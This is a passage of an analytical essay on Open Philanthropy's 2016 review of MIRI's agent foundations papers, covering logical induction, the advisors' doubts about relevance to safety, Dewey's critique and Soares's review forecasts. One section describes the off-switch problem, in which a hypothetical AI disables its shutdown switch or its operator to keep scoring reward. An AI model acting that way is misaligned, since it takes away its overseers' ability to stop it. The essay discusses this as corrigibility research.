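Open Philanthropy had asked how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The first external reviewer thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher with the right background could reproduce them in "a couple of weeks", though writing out a correct proof might take a month or two. The second thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in "a day or two".

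The shorter estimate looks unreliable. The second reviewer based it on the claim that the paper shows only that the algorithm finishes in finite time. One paragraph of the paper covers that, explaining why each step of EvOp requires only finitely many comparisons. The theorem is about convergence to optimal predictions, as the same reviewer wrote in the summary. A student is also unlikely to produce in two days a proof that left an expert with several doubts. The first reviewer's estimate is more believable, but even a month or two is not long for a three-author result from a research institute.

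Soares didn't dispute that the algorithm was "pretty easy to come up with", but he defended the result against the first reviewer. He wrote that it still wasn't very large but was less trivial than the reviewer had recognised, because EvOp succeeds in environments like the coin example. The reviewer had acknowledged that both the impossibility result and the positive one were new to the literature.

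Soares had expected roughly these reviews. He had given the paper an 8 percent chance of a "good" external review, the lowest of the four papers, with 57 percent for "meh" and 35 percent for "bad". He had predicted that reviewers would sense that it forced a problem into a field where it didn't fit, which he said "is true". He had also expected them to complain about missing standard simplifications. In his reply, he said the advisor's comments were the response he had imagined.

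### Two halves of one result

The online learning paper and *Inductive Coherence* each have something the other lacks. An inductively coherent program might still give every digit a 98 percent chance of being a 7. EvOp, the online learning paper's algorithm, can learn that about a tenth of the digits are 7s if it has the right forecaster to copy. But Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a statement and its negation to sum to 1.

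MIRI was surprised that the simple methods didn't combine. The method in *Inductive Coherence* checks only for contradictions and ignores track records, so if nobody has proved anything about the late digits of π, it doesn't treat the frequencies of the early digits as evidence about them. EvOp relies entirely on forecasters' track records, measured by their past losses, and never checks whether its answers to two related questions are compatible.

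Open Philanthropy did not ask any reviewer to judge this claim. Each of its questionnaires covered one paper but linked to the MIRI post that introduced both, and the first external reviewer of the online learning paper quoted from that post. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that someone of the calibre of Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, would probably be at least a little excited after seeing the papers together, and would call them "very preliminary". He gave a 70 percent chance that Christiano would consider the pair legitimate progress on logical uncertainty.

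A sceptical reader had little evidence that the two goals conflict. Neither paper proves it, and Soares wrote that the methods were incompatible "on the surface". Such an observation can help researchers decide what to look for next, but others can judge its value only by what those researchers find. MIRI already had a result but had not yet made it public.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

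The result was logical induction, which MIRI published in September 2016, the same month it announced the grant. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of $0.30 means a probability of 30 percent. Every day the program sets the prices while a separate process proves theorems, which gradually settles what the shares are worth.

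A trader is an algorithm that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices, in time polynomial in the number of days so far. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with what has been proved so far. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader can exploit the market.

This one requirement covers both halves of the problem. If the prices of "this digit is a 7" and "this digit is not a 7" kept adding up to $0.90, a trader could buy one share of each every day, be certain of $1 back each time, and make an unlimited profit. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore come to total $1.

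Suppose the price of "the digit in position 10ⁿ is a 7" stays at $0.30 while only about one in ten of these digits turns out to be a 7. A trader can sell a share for $0.30, wait until someone has calculated the digit, and then sell a share on the next one. The trader pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it earns about $0.20 per share on average. Its profits grow without limit and it never has more than one bet outstanding, so the price can't stay that high.

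Waiting between bets is the same precaution that EvOp takes. A trader who sold a share every day without waiting could face huge possible losses before any results arrived, just as the gambler in the coin example makes a thousand identical predictions on a single toss. In the new framework, the limit on losses discourages this automatically.

A program can meet the criterion by following an ever longer list of traders, giving each one a budget, and setting every day's prices so that their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Soares called the result much more interesting and general than the two papers. He also credited it with some success in avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference, the subject of the theorem-prover paper.

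That is good evidence for his claim about the pair, but it doesn't contradict the reviewers. They thought the online learning paper was a modest result with an awkward model and a careless proof, and Soares accepted most of that. The reviewers could not have known about the paper's successor, because MIRI had not written it up and was still keeping it confidential. Beckstead's list of the work under review includes a "secret result" for "only Paul and Daniel", evidently the logical induction result that Christiano and Dewey reviewed.

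Soares's forecasts cover the four papers but not the secret result, so there is no record of how he expected the two reviewers to respond to it. Open Philanthropy got a favourable outside opinion on logical induction only in 2017, after it had decided the size of the first grant.

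## The advisors' doubts that the research would make AI safer

Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisors separately whether the research was relevant to safety, because even an excellent theorem about ideal reasoning might not make AI safer. It concluded that agent foundations had "little potential" to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it would consider supporting. Open Philanthropy called this judgement "particularly tentative" and wrote that it was not confident it fully understood the research. The grant page repeats the conclusion with the milder phrase "limited potential".

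There was a "strong consensus" among the advisors that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning (training large neural networks on data). Open Philanthropy uses the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. More generally, the advisors didn't think solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to find, and some thought versions of the research direction could have significant value if MIRI pursued them effectively. Christiano tended to be the most optimistic.

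Four of the advisors' overall ratings, which compare a paper with other approaches to safe AI, are public:

| Paper | Advisor's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem-prover paper | "Fairly typical" | Its assumptions about future AI are less plausible than those behind some other safety work, but if they hold, the case for its relevance is stronger |
| Theorem-prover paper | "Less promising than usual" | AI systems probably won't face the problem, and if they do, there will be more time and easier solutions |
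| *Inductive Coherence* | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" | Flawed reasoning is an unlikely source of danger, and flaws of this sort are especially unlikely |
| Online learning paper | "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" | The technical contribution is too small |

None of the four advisors rated a paper above ordinary safety research, but their ratings weren't scathing either. The advisor who answered "fairly typical" thought most AI safety research was speculative and useful only under particular assumptions about how people will build AI. Open Philanthropy published neither review of logical induction, so some of the more favourable opinions may be missing.

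### Heuristic reasoners and theorem provers

The advisor who gave the theorem-prover paper the lower rating expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which rely on rules of thumb and learned judgement and use logic only where it helps. Such a system wouldn't need a general proof that its successor is safe, so the Löbian obstacle wouldn't stop it. People might also build tools that aren't agents, an idea Karnofsky had argued for in 2012. The field would have to change course a great deal before AI reasoned by proof, which would leave more time to solve the problem.

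The other advisor thought that a probabilistic reasoner could probably trust itself based on the kind of evidence people use to judge their own reliability, and expected engineers to train systems to reason well and then test whether they did. But the advisor also wrote that anyone who found the case against MIRI clear-cut had probably not engaged with it seriously, because proof is a powerful tool and nobody fully understands how to apply it to systems like these. The advisor thought the work could become very relevant if engineers managed to prove that an AI with wide freedom of action would never do something "obviously dumb".

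Soares conceded much of this. He wrote that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and he agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't face a similar problem, since people more or less manage to trust themselves. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, and it used logic because logic is the main mathematical tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7".

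He disputed that heuristics make the problem go away. If a heuristic approximates an ideal that doesn't work, he argued, the heuristic probably won't work very well either. He added that diagonalisation, which defeats a reasoner with a case that refers to the reasoner's own answer, isn't specific to logic. Suppose a program predicts, by any method, what other programs will print. A program D can run the predictor on D itself and get back a probability p that D will print 1. D then prints 0 if p is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives D's actual output a probability above 1/2, so its squared error on D is at least 1/4, which is the error it gets by answering 1/2.

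Self-reference causes trouble for reasoners of every kind, but the trouble may not matter in practice. Someone who has to guess aloud what a contrary friend will do next is in the predictor's position, and no serious harm results. The advisors could accept everything said about D and still expect a system to learn from experience which of its own judgements to rely on.

Soares replied that the research was about equally valuable whether people used an AI system as a tool or as an agent. If the problems seemed not to apply to tools, he suspected a miscommunication. He planned to write more about this but didn't explain it in his reply.

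### Guarantees about the long run

The advisor who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* objected that its definition describes what a program will do eventually. A real system thinks for a limited time and then acts, and the advisor wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably when it acted.

The definition does leave this completely open. An inductively coherent program would remain inductively coherent if we changed its output to give every sentence, contradictions included, a probability of 0.99 at every stage up to stage N. The definition's three conditions all concern limits, and a limit doesn't depend on any finite number of stages. This holds even if N is 10¹⁰⁰ and nobody will ever run the program for that long.

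The advisor could imagine the long-run properties mattering if AI systems had nearly unlimited computing power. Otherwise, the paper would be valuable only if other researchers could reuse its ideas. The advisor wasn't optimistic about that, and guessed that a lot of work in mathematical logic would be about equally useful. The advisor seemed more interested in the difficulty of reconciling this notion of good reasoning with the one in the online learning paper, and could imagine that studying it would lead to something useful.

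Soares described the research as using simple mathematical models to fill the most basic gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning. He didn't claim that limit theorems show how a system will behave after an hour. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, since a method that goes wrong even with unlimited time is a poor ideal to approximate. But a funder can't tell from it how many more steps are needed before the theory applies to a machine with limited time.

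### Strength and safety

The same advisor thought the paper confused being good at reasoning with being safe. A system that misses some pattern in mathematics can still be safe if it is well calibrated, so that it is suitably unsure about whatever it can't prove. An inductively coherent system could be dangerous because it can be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing time would correct the mistake. The advisor expected any danger from reasoning to come from some subtle pathology, and was much less worried about a system that was merely too weak to exploit a pattern.

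Soares replied that he was "completely on board" with the idea that the perfect is the enemy of the good. That doesn't address the objection, because the advisor thought MIRI had aimed at the wrong quality and would have objected to a less ambitious version too.

He gives a better answer in his comments on the online learning review, where he argues that a sufficiently advanced system has an incentive to correct its own irrationalities because they interfere with its goals. A safety measure that relies on the system reasoning badly in some respect may therefore fail as the system improves. This is a good reason for safety researchers to study good reasoning, but it doesn't apply to the advisor's example, because a weak system with well-calibrated doubts isn't being irrational.

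Research that explains how to reason better might also help people build more powerful AI. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) collects the published arguments for and against HRAD, including this one against it. Wei Dai, an early writer on these topics, made this argument several times and gave it as a reason for stopping his own research on decision theory. None of the advisors raised it in a published review.

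### AlphaGo and double Q-learning

When Open Philanthropy asked for better approaches, the advisor on *Inductive Coherence* suggested studying systems that already existed. One example was AlphaGo, the program that had beaten one of the world's best Go players that spring. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position, and these estimates ought to fit together much as the probabilities of logical statements do. If one of its own moves leads from position s₁ to position s₂, and it has a winning strategy from s₂, then it also has one from s₁, so it should have

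P(win from s₁) ≥ P(win from s₂).

The advisor pointed out that such a system would play perfectly with unlimited search, or with unlimited training of a perfectly flexible network. The advisor was fairly certain that increasing both together would give much stronger guarantees than the equivalent of inductive coherence.

This is probably true of Go, but Go avoids the problem MIRI found hard. A finite search can settle every Go position, whereas a computer program may run forever and some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved. The example does support the advisor's broader point that results come more easily when researchers have a definite system to study.

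The other example was a known fault in Q-learning, a popular method for training a system by reward. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action will bring, and it updates these estimates using the best-looking action at the next step. When the estimates are noisy, the best-looking action tends to be one that the system has overestimated. Suppose two actions are each worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. At least one of the two estimates is +1 three times out of four, so the higher one averages

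3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.5.

With ten such actions, the average is about 0.998. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, chooses the action with the highest estimate in one set and takes that action's value from the other. In this example, the errors in the second set are independent of the choice, so the average is 0, the correct value. Researchers had recently applied the method to deep reinforcement learning and improved its performance.

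The advisor noted that in a system that reasons, the same fault could appear as systematic overconfidence. The advisor considered this work an example of good research in the area, which finds a particular way a real method goes wrong, explains it and fixes it. The advisor on the online learning paper made similar suggestions, including work on learning with limited memory and on how much statistical accuracy a learner must give up to save computing time.

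Soares agreed that this was a good place to focus effort. But he expected the machine learning community to do this work without MIRI, so he thought MIRI's researchers would add more by working on problems the community was unlikely to take up. That is a sound reason for a small institute to choose neglected problems, but only if those problems matter.

### Planning for a wrong model

The advisor on the online learning paper found a better argument for MIRI's research after talking with the other reviewers. It starts from the danger that a system will learn with the wrong kind of model. One remedy is to consider an enormous range of models, such as every program up to some great length, in the hope that the right one is among them. Finding the right model from the data is then comparatively easy, but no real computer can do the calculations exactly. In practice engineers use shortcuts, which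 spoil most of the guarantees. A good theory of logical uncertainty might restore some of them, for example by defining how unsure a system should be when it has had to cut its calculations short.

This advisor was still unsatisfied with the hope that a large enough range of models will include the right one. Solomonoff induction shows how this can fail. It covers only worlds that a program can generate, and no program can carry out Solomonoff induction, so it leaves out any world containing a second reasoner of the same kind.

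MIRI was worried about such cases too, and the advisor cited its work on them. The advisor thought MIRI responded by trying very hard to find the right family of models. The advisor preferred to assume that people will get something wrong and to make systems robust to the mistake, and expected this to lead to quite a different research agenda. The advisor was uneasy about MIRI's approach but thought it worthwhile for someone to explore it.

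Soares replied to five other passages of this review but not to this argument. It deserved an answer because the advisor had stated the case for MIRI's research well and still preferred another plan. MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, which includes the tank classifier, was closer to what the advisor wanted.

### What Soares thought they really disagreed about

Soares and this advisor agreed that people can probably make a system safer if they understand the theory behind it. The advisor considered this a relatively good reason to study logical uncertainty, but was otherwise not convinced that the topic had much to do with safety. Soares wrote that this reason was close to his own main one.

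Soares also described the problem more abstractly. Let f(a) be how good the universe will be if an AI takes action a. The AI has to find an a that makes f(a) large. Calculating f exactly would take too much computation, so choosing an action is a problem of logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to define what "if the AI takes action a" means, given that a deterministic program will in fact take only one action. Soares was worried because nobody knew how to handle the logical uncertainty or define these hypotheticals properly, even in principle.

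But the description is general enough to also fit AlphaGo, which picks excellent moves without any such theory. Engineers can evidently build systems that choose well before anyone can say in principle what choosing well is. The advisors and Soares disagreed about whether engineers could also make such systems safe.

Both sides expected that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. Soares thought that aligning those systems without that understanding would be much harder than the advisors believed. He thought this was one of two disagreements that explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors'.

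The other disagreement was about how easily basic research can change which kind of transformative AI comes first. Soares thought it was easier than the advisors did. His example of a change on the right scale was the move from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning. He hoped for another such move, towards AI whose abstract reasoning people can understand in a principled way.

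His case for agent foundations requires both that alignment is close to hopeless without principled understanding and that research could redirect the whole field. If companies will build opaque systems whatever a small institute publishes, even a good theory of reasoning changes nothing, and anyone who cares about the danger should do something else. There is also no need to redirect the field if training and testing can make opaque systems safe enough.

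Neither side offered much evidence about whether the field could be redirected. The advisor who said that theorem-proving AI was probably a long way off mostly treated the course of AI research as fixed. Soares did not explain how a team of seven could bring about a change as large as the rise of deep learning, which took many people decades of work. He acknowledged a further disagreement about whether MIRI's approach could cause such a shift even if MIRI carried it out well.

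### Dewey's explanation

On its grant page, Open Philanthropy promised a fuller account of its reasoning about agent foundations. Dewey, who by then led its work on technical AI safety, published one in 2017 as his own current thinking. He wrote that parts of it were very likely mistaken. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI's staff had sent him many comments, but instead of revising it heavily, he published it so that other people could respond.

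He had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp argument for HRAD, so he settled on a simple one. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and after some point people may be unable to intervene. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will make a lot of mistakes, and even a minor mistake is likely to be catastrophic, so they should work out such an account first. The argument relies on the value of basic understanding in avoiding failures that nobody has foreseen, so it doesn't depend on any particular failure.

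Soares called this a decent summary but amended the part about minor mistakes. He was worried about early design choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align, though he didn't think an AI system had to be free of bugs. He compared these choices to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of recording its length at the start. If the zero is missing, the program carries on into whatever is next in memory, and decades later this is still a major source of security holes.

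Dewey accepted much of the basic case, including that existing theories such as AIXI are unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave HRAD only about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI around the time advanced AI first became possible, if it reached a high level of maturity and researchers did relatively little other work on alignment. When he allowed for other research, his estimate fell to around 10 percent, which he considered the figure that mattered for decisions.

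The 20 percent mostly reflects doubt that HRAD's theories would apply to real systems. Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict or fix a problem in an actual AI system. Solomonoff induction and AIXI were close to what MIRI wanted to produce, and they hadn't been applied in this way either, though two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. He also thought that applying such theories might take too much computing, or that any workable approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. (He gave some weight as well to HRAD's having few strong advocates among AI researchers.)

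Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combines ideas the field was already using. He thought people like Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes were better precedents. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

Dewey's lower figure came from an alternative that draws heavily on Christiano's writing. Engineers could train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, so that a very harmful decision would have to result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system wouldn't have to copy human judgement perfectly, because a system with even a vague idea of what people want would know that they don't want to be killed, and one that was roughly right would ask before doing anything drastic. Dewey thought this approach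 suited the machine learning of the day and would cope better with unforeseen problems. If it left dangerous gaps in understanding, he expected some of them to show up as failures in earlier, weaker systems, though he was fairly sure that some kinds of failure would not.

One critic objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to write out as code, which made it easier to criticise, and that many of its problems would also arise in MIRI's approach. He said that Solomonoff induction and logical induction have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning.

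How much Dewey's doubts count against HRAD depends on what HRAD is for. Rice and Manheim distinguish a theory that would let people build at least one advanced AI system they understand from a theory that would predict the behaviour of any AI system, including an opaque neural network. They found that some critics, including Dewey, seemed to attribute the second, more ambitious goal to MIRI, but they found no MIRI researcher who had argued for it. Dewey's objection that the axioms don't fit modern machine learning is serious for a theory meant to cover every system. If the aim is to build a new kind of system, his more relevant objections are the amount of computing required and the risk that someone else builds advanced AI first with deep learning.

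MIRI's staff usually made a looser argument, which Rice and Manheim call "deconfusion". In his reply to Dewey, Soares expected HRAD to help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure, because people who understand reasoning better are more likely to notice and fix what goes wrong. This argument doesn't require the research to produce an exact theory. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks this is a weakness, because an inexact theory can't support the several further steps between understanding rationality and building a safe machine.

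### The prediction ten years later

The advisors' 20-year period runs until 2036. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but so far the advisors' scenario looks right. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes deep learning as the general way of training advanced AI, and at the end of 2026 it still is. MIRI's researchers came to expect much the same. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of them about when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median answer was nine years, or about 2032. Because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some of them found it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying system with few or no further advances in algorithms.

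Deep learning came first, but that doesn't prove the research was unnecessary. Dewey's percentages were for a mature HRAD theory, and none was ever developed, so nobody has found out whether one would have helped. Some evidence suggests that the results have had little direct use. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* discusses agent foundations under "safety by design", a category in which it counts only two company papers. Some researchers are still interested in principled designs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. Ideally, both of its main parts would handle uncertainty by correct Bayesian reasoning.

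People still disagree about how hard alignment is without principled understanding. In a discussion of MIRI's fundraising appeal (2025), a MIRI employee argued that deep learning has made alignment harder, because engineers now grow systems they don't understand instead of building them from parts they understand. Clara Collier, in a review quoted in the same discussion, suggests that deep learning might make alignment easier, because the most capable systems learn from human writing and so take in human values and ways of thinking. The employee firmly rejected this.

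MIRI has never said that agent foundations was a mistake. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports disappointment with a different set of research directions, which MIRI had begun in 2017. In mid-2024 MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, because Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". It praised the team's "stellar work", and the employee who commented in 2025, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public communication and policy change as its new top priority, in the hope of international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Soares's case in 2016 rested on two beliefs. MIRI still holds the one about how hard alignment is, but it no longer expects basic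 research to change the course of AI in time.

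## MIRI's case that the papers were the wrong thing to judge

Open Philanthropy called its doubts about relevance particularly tentative, but it was somewhat surer about progress. It described the opinion of both groups as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-prover paper as an exception. That description also doesn't fit Kosoy's draft, which divided its reviewers. Summarizing a conversation with its technical advisors, Open Philanthropy said that all the reviewed work together was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in that time.

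That is a low estimate for a research institute. The four papers have seven authors between them, and the total presumably includes logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not explain how much each result counted towards the total. It was also less sure of its technical judgement than the comparison suggests. On the page for its next grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it wrote that it had found the technical quality of the research hard to evaluate in 2016.

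MIRI agreed that two of the papers were easy. Its defence was that difficulty is a poor measure of this kind of work.

### Yudkowsky on simple ideas

Yudkowsky had made this argument in an email before the reviews began. Open Philanthropy received excerpts in advance, and Soares later published them. Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. People joke that they would want an AI to have one but would not want to be the person holding it. He wrote that progress starts when someone sees the open problem behind the joke.

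The problem is how to build a system that neither resists its off switch nor tries to get someone to press it. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed one approach, called utility indifference. Suppose a system expects to score 100 if it keeps running and 0 if its operator turns it off. It then has a reason to disable the switch or the operator. If the designers add a bonus of 100 when the operator presses the switch, the system expects the same score either way and no longer has that reason.

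Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found that Armstrong's original version did not work at all. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because anyone who has met the idea knows there is a problem to solve. A solution that assumes unlimited computing power would come next, and one that works with real machine learning would come much later. He thought much of the benefit to the world came from getting more people past the stage of joking, which takes no complicated mathematics.

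He was suspicious of hard proofs. People who compete to look clever, he wrote, drift towards problems that let them produce clever-looking proofs. When one of MIRI's own solutions looked hard, he took it to mean that its researchers were "flailing around" in a subject they did not yet understand. He thought the techniques that end up in a safe AI would probably have a core that fits into three paragraphs, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent five years on the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." His example was causal models, which represent what causes what. Their core idea is simple, although Judea Pearl, who developed it, proved many difficult things about it.

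If Yudkowsky is right, Open Philanthropy learned little by asking how long a graduate student would need to get the same results. Good safety ideas and trivial ones would both do badly on that question, so a funder needs another way to tell them apart, such as whether other people adopt the idea. Causal models pass that test easily. The off-switch problem has done fairly well too. When MIRI (2016) took questions from the public that October, it could point to joint work by the Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind on systems that accept correction. However, the off-switch problem belongs to a different part of MIRI's agenda from the five results under review.

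Yudkowsky's argument also reverses the reviewers' ranking. The theorem-prover paper impressed them most, but by his reasoning its intricate parts are the least likely to end up in a real system. Logical induction fits his description better. Its main requirement, that no trader can exploit the market, takes only a few sentences to state, and the hard part is proving what follows from it.

### Finding the question

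Soares made a related argument about the two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues, in the comments under MIRI's fundraising post. He called them technically unimpressive, meaning that the results are easy to get once you are looking for them. The proof in the online learning paper, which was the one with gaps, had taken less than a week. The external reviewers had guessed a day or two and a couple of weeks, so they had judged the effort fairly well.

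Soares thought the impressive part of the work came before the mathematics. Scott Garrabrant, the main author, had noticed that AIXI fails at tasks that involve reasoning about itself and that no simple patch would help. He then identified two abilities that AIXI might be missing, which became the subjects of the two papers, and saw that the obvious method for each ruled out the other. Soares thought the reviewers had mostly judged how hard it was to get from these insights to a formal proof. He considered this reasonable, because the difficulty of an informal insight is much harder to judge afterwards.

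MIRI is therefore asking for credit for the step that outsiders find hardest to check. The reviewers also looked beyond the proofs. In the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, an external reviewer of each paper doubted that it modelled the right problem, and the one on *Inductive Coherence* complained that its authors did not seem to be thinking about their own motivation. Both reviewers had considered the question and disliked it. They may have been wrong, but MIRI had to show why, not just repeat that the question was the hard part.

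Soares had better evidence in some results that Open Philanthropy did not review. He described MIRI's most interesting findings as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", and one of his examples came from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Someone who follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, since the money is already there or not, and usually gets only $1,000. In the medical version of the puzzle, a gene causes both a disease and a harmless habit. Someone who follows evidential decision theory gives up the habit because having it would be evidence that they have the gene, although giving it up does nothing for their health.

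Soares and Fallenstein wanted a single rule that does better than the first person on the first puzzle and better than the second person on the second. They found one by adding non-causal links to causal diagrams. A reader new to the field can see what the question is and why someone might want an answer. Most reviewers could not say this of the two papers on logical uncertainty.

### Soares's forecasts

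Beckstead had invited Soares to predict the reviews by giving probabilities for "good", "bad", "meh" and "I don't know what this is". Soares left out the last option and warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers. For the external reviews, he gave these:

| Result | Bad | Meh | Good | Published external reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2 |
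| Online learning paper | 35% | 57% | 8% | 2 |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | 0 |
| Theorem-prover paper | 25% | 65% | 10% | 1 |

The Brier rule is a standard way to score such forecasts. For each review, take the difference between the forecast and the outcome in every category, with 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others, then square the differences and add them up. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong category scores 2. If the theorem-prover review counts as "good", Soares's score for it is

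(0.25 − 0)² + (0.65 − 0)² + (0.10 − 1)² = 0.0625 + 0.4225 + 0.81 ≈ 1.30.

Open Philanthropy did not ask reviewers for a grade, so anyone who scores the forecasts has to assign one. This is a plausible set:

| Review | What the reviewer thought | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem-prover paper | "An important milestone" | Good | 1.30 |
| *Inductive Coherence*, first | Clear and apparently correct, but "not that useful" | Meh | 0.24 |
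| *Inductive Coherence*, second | "Not extremely impressed", though others might differ | Meh | 0.24 |
| Online learning paper, first | New results, but a faulty proof and only vague relevance | Bad | 0.75 |
| Online learning paper, second | Adds "very little to what is already known" | Bad | 0.75 |

The mean is 0.66. Giving each category a probability of one third would score 0.67 on every review, so on these grades Soares did about as well as he would have by guessing blindly.

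Two of the grades are debatable, though, and the result depends on them. The first reviewer of the online learning paper thought that its findings were new and that the proof could probably be repaired. If that counts as "meh", the mean falls to 0.57, and if the other review of the paper does too, it falls to 0.48. But the first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* didn't find the results particularly interesting and listed five objections. Changing only that grade to "bad" raises the mean to 0.82. Most of the damage comes from the theorem-prover paper, without which the original mean would be 0.50.

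Five reviews of three papers are too few to show whether Soares forecasts well. If his probabilities had been exactly right, he could have expected an average of about 0.54, and a single review can move the average by more than the difference between 0.54 and 0.66. Adding up his probabilities is more informative. They imply about three reviews of "meh", 1.4 of "bad" and 0.7 of "good", and the table shows two, two and one. He was roughly right about the overall mix of grades but wrong about which paper would do best.

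He wrongly expected most reviewers not to understand the theorem-prover paper and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem. The reviewer correctly explained what the theorem rules out and why the paper's approach avoids it.

Soares also said he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, although he expected some to think they had, especially in the theorem-prover paper. Nobody alleged an error in that paper, but one reviewer wrote of the online learning paper that "the validity of the results cannot be established", and the other found one of its definitions ambiguous. MIRI had to publish clarifications, so this comes close to the surprise he described, even though the theorem survived. It is probably the most useful thing to come out of the forecasts, because whether a proof has a gap is a matter of fact rather than taste in research problems.

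Soares forecast separately how the advisors would rate each paper's progress on MIRI's own terms and its value for AI safety. On progress, he gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45 percent chance of a "good" and the theorem-prover paper 50 percent. On value for safety, he thought "bad" was the most likely verdict for both, at 45 and 55 percent respectively. The published reviews of the theorem-prover paper fit his forecasts well, since one advisor called it a meaningful step forward and neither expected the problem it addresses to arise in practice. The advisor on *Inductive Coherence* was less impressed than Soares had hoped.

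He would have been very surprised if an advisor had claimed to understand both the result and exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and had still found the result beside the point. No published review fits that description. The advisor on the online learning paper did think it missed the fundamental obstacles, but was not entirely sure which obstacles MIRI had in mind.

### What a correct forecast proves

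MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that poor reviews were likely either way. Suppose a funder starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviews would be poor 90 percent of the time if it hadn't. If they would also be poor 80 percent of the time when it had, poor reviews should lower the funder's estimate only to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 47%.

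If good work would get poor reviews only 40 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 31 percent. (These numbers are illustrative, and neither side gave figures.) The two sides disagree about which case is closer to the truth. A forecast of poor reviews can't settle that, because a researcher who knew their work was weak would make the same forecast.

Earlier reviews also gave Soares reason to expect a lukewarm reception. He told Beckstead that the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* would probably resemble those from IJCAI, a large AI conference, and that he didn't generally expect anything better than the peer reviews he had already forwarded. That experience makes his forecast honest and sensible, but the forecast isn't independent support for MIRI's explanation of why outsiders responded that way.

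The theorem-prover review is better evidence, and it counts somewhat against MIRI. A stranger with the right background read, understood and praised the paper, apparently without any back-and-forth. MIRI can answer that this paper belonged to an established field, whereas the two on logical uncertainty fitted awkwardly into theirs. Still, the review shows that outsiders could recognise good work from MIRI, so their indifference to the other two papers is a bit more telling.

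A prediction of success would have been a stronger test. Soares came closest to making one about the grain of truth paper, but Open Philanthropy did not send that paper out for review. He had also expected the two logical uncertainty papers together to interest someone like Scott Aaronson. By October, according to MIRI, Aaronson thought the logical induction paper was important and theoretically interesting. This only partly confirms Soares's expectation, because the logical induction paper was a successor to the two he had in mind.

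### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, a doctor who had criticised MIRI's lack of tangible results four and a half years earlier, commented on the reviews under MIRI's fundraising post. He thought the graduate student comparison was harsh, given how Open Philanthropy had selected the papers. He was less troubled by the doubts about relevance than by the poor opinion of the work itself, because it seemed good to have people trying different approaches in such an obscure subject.

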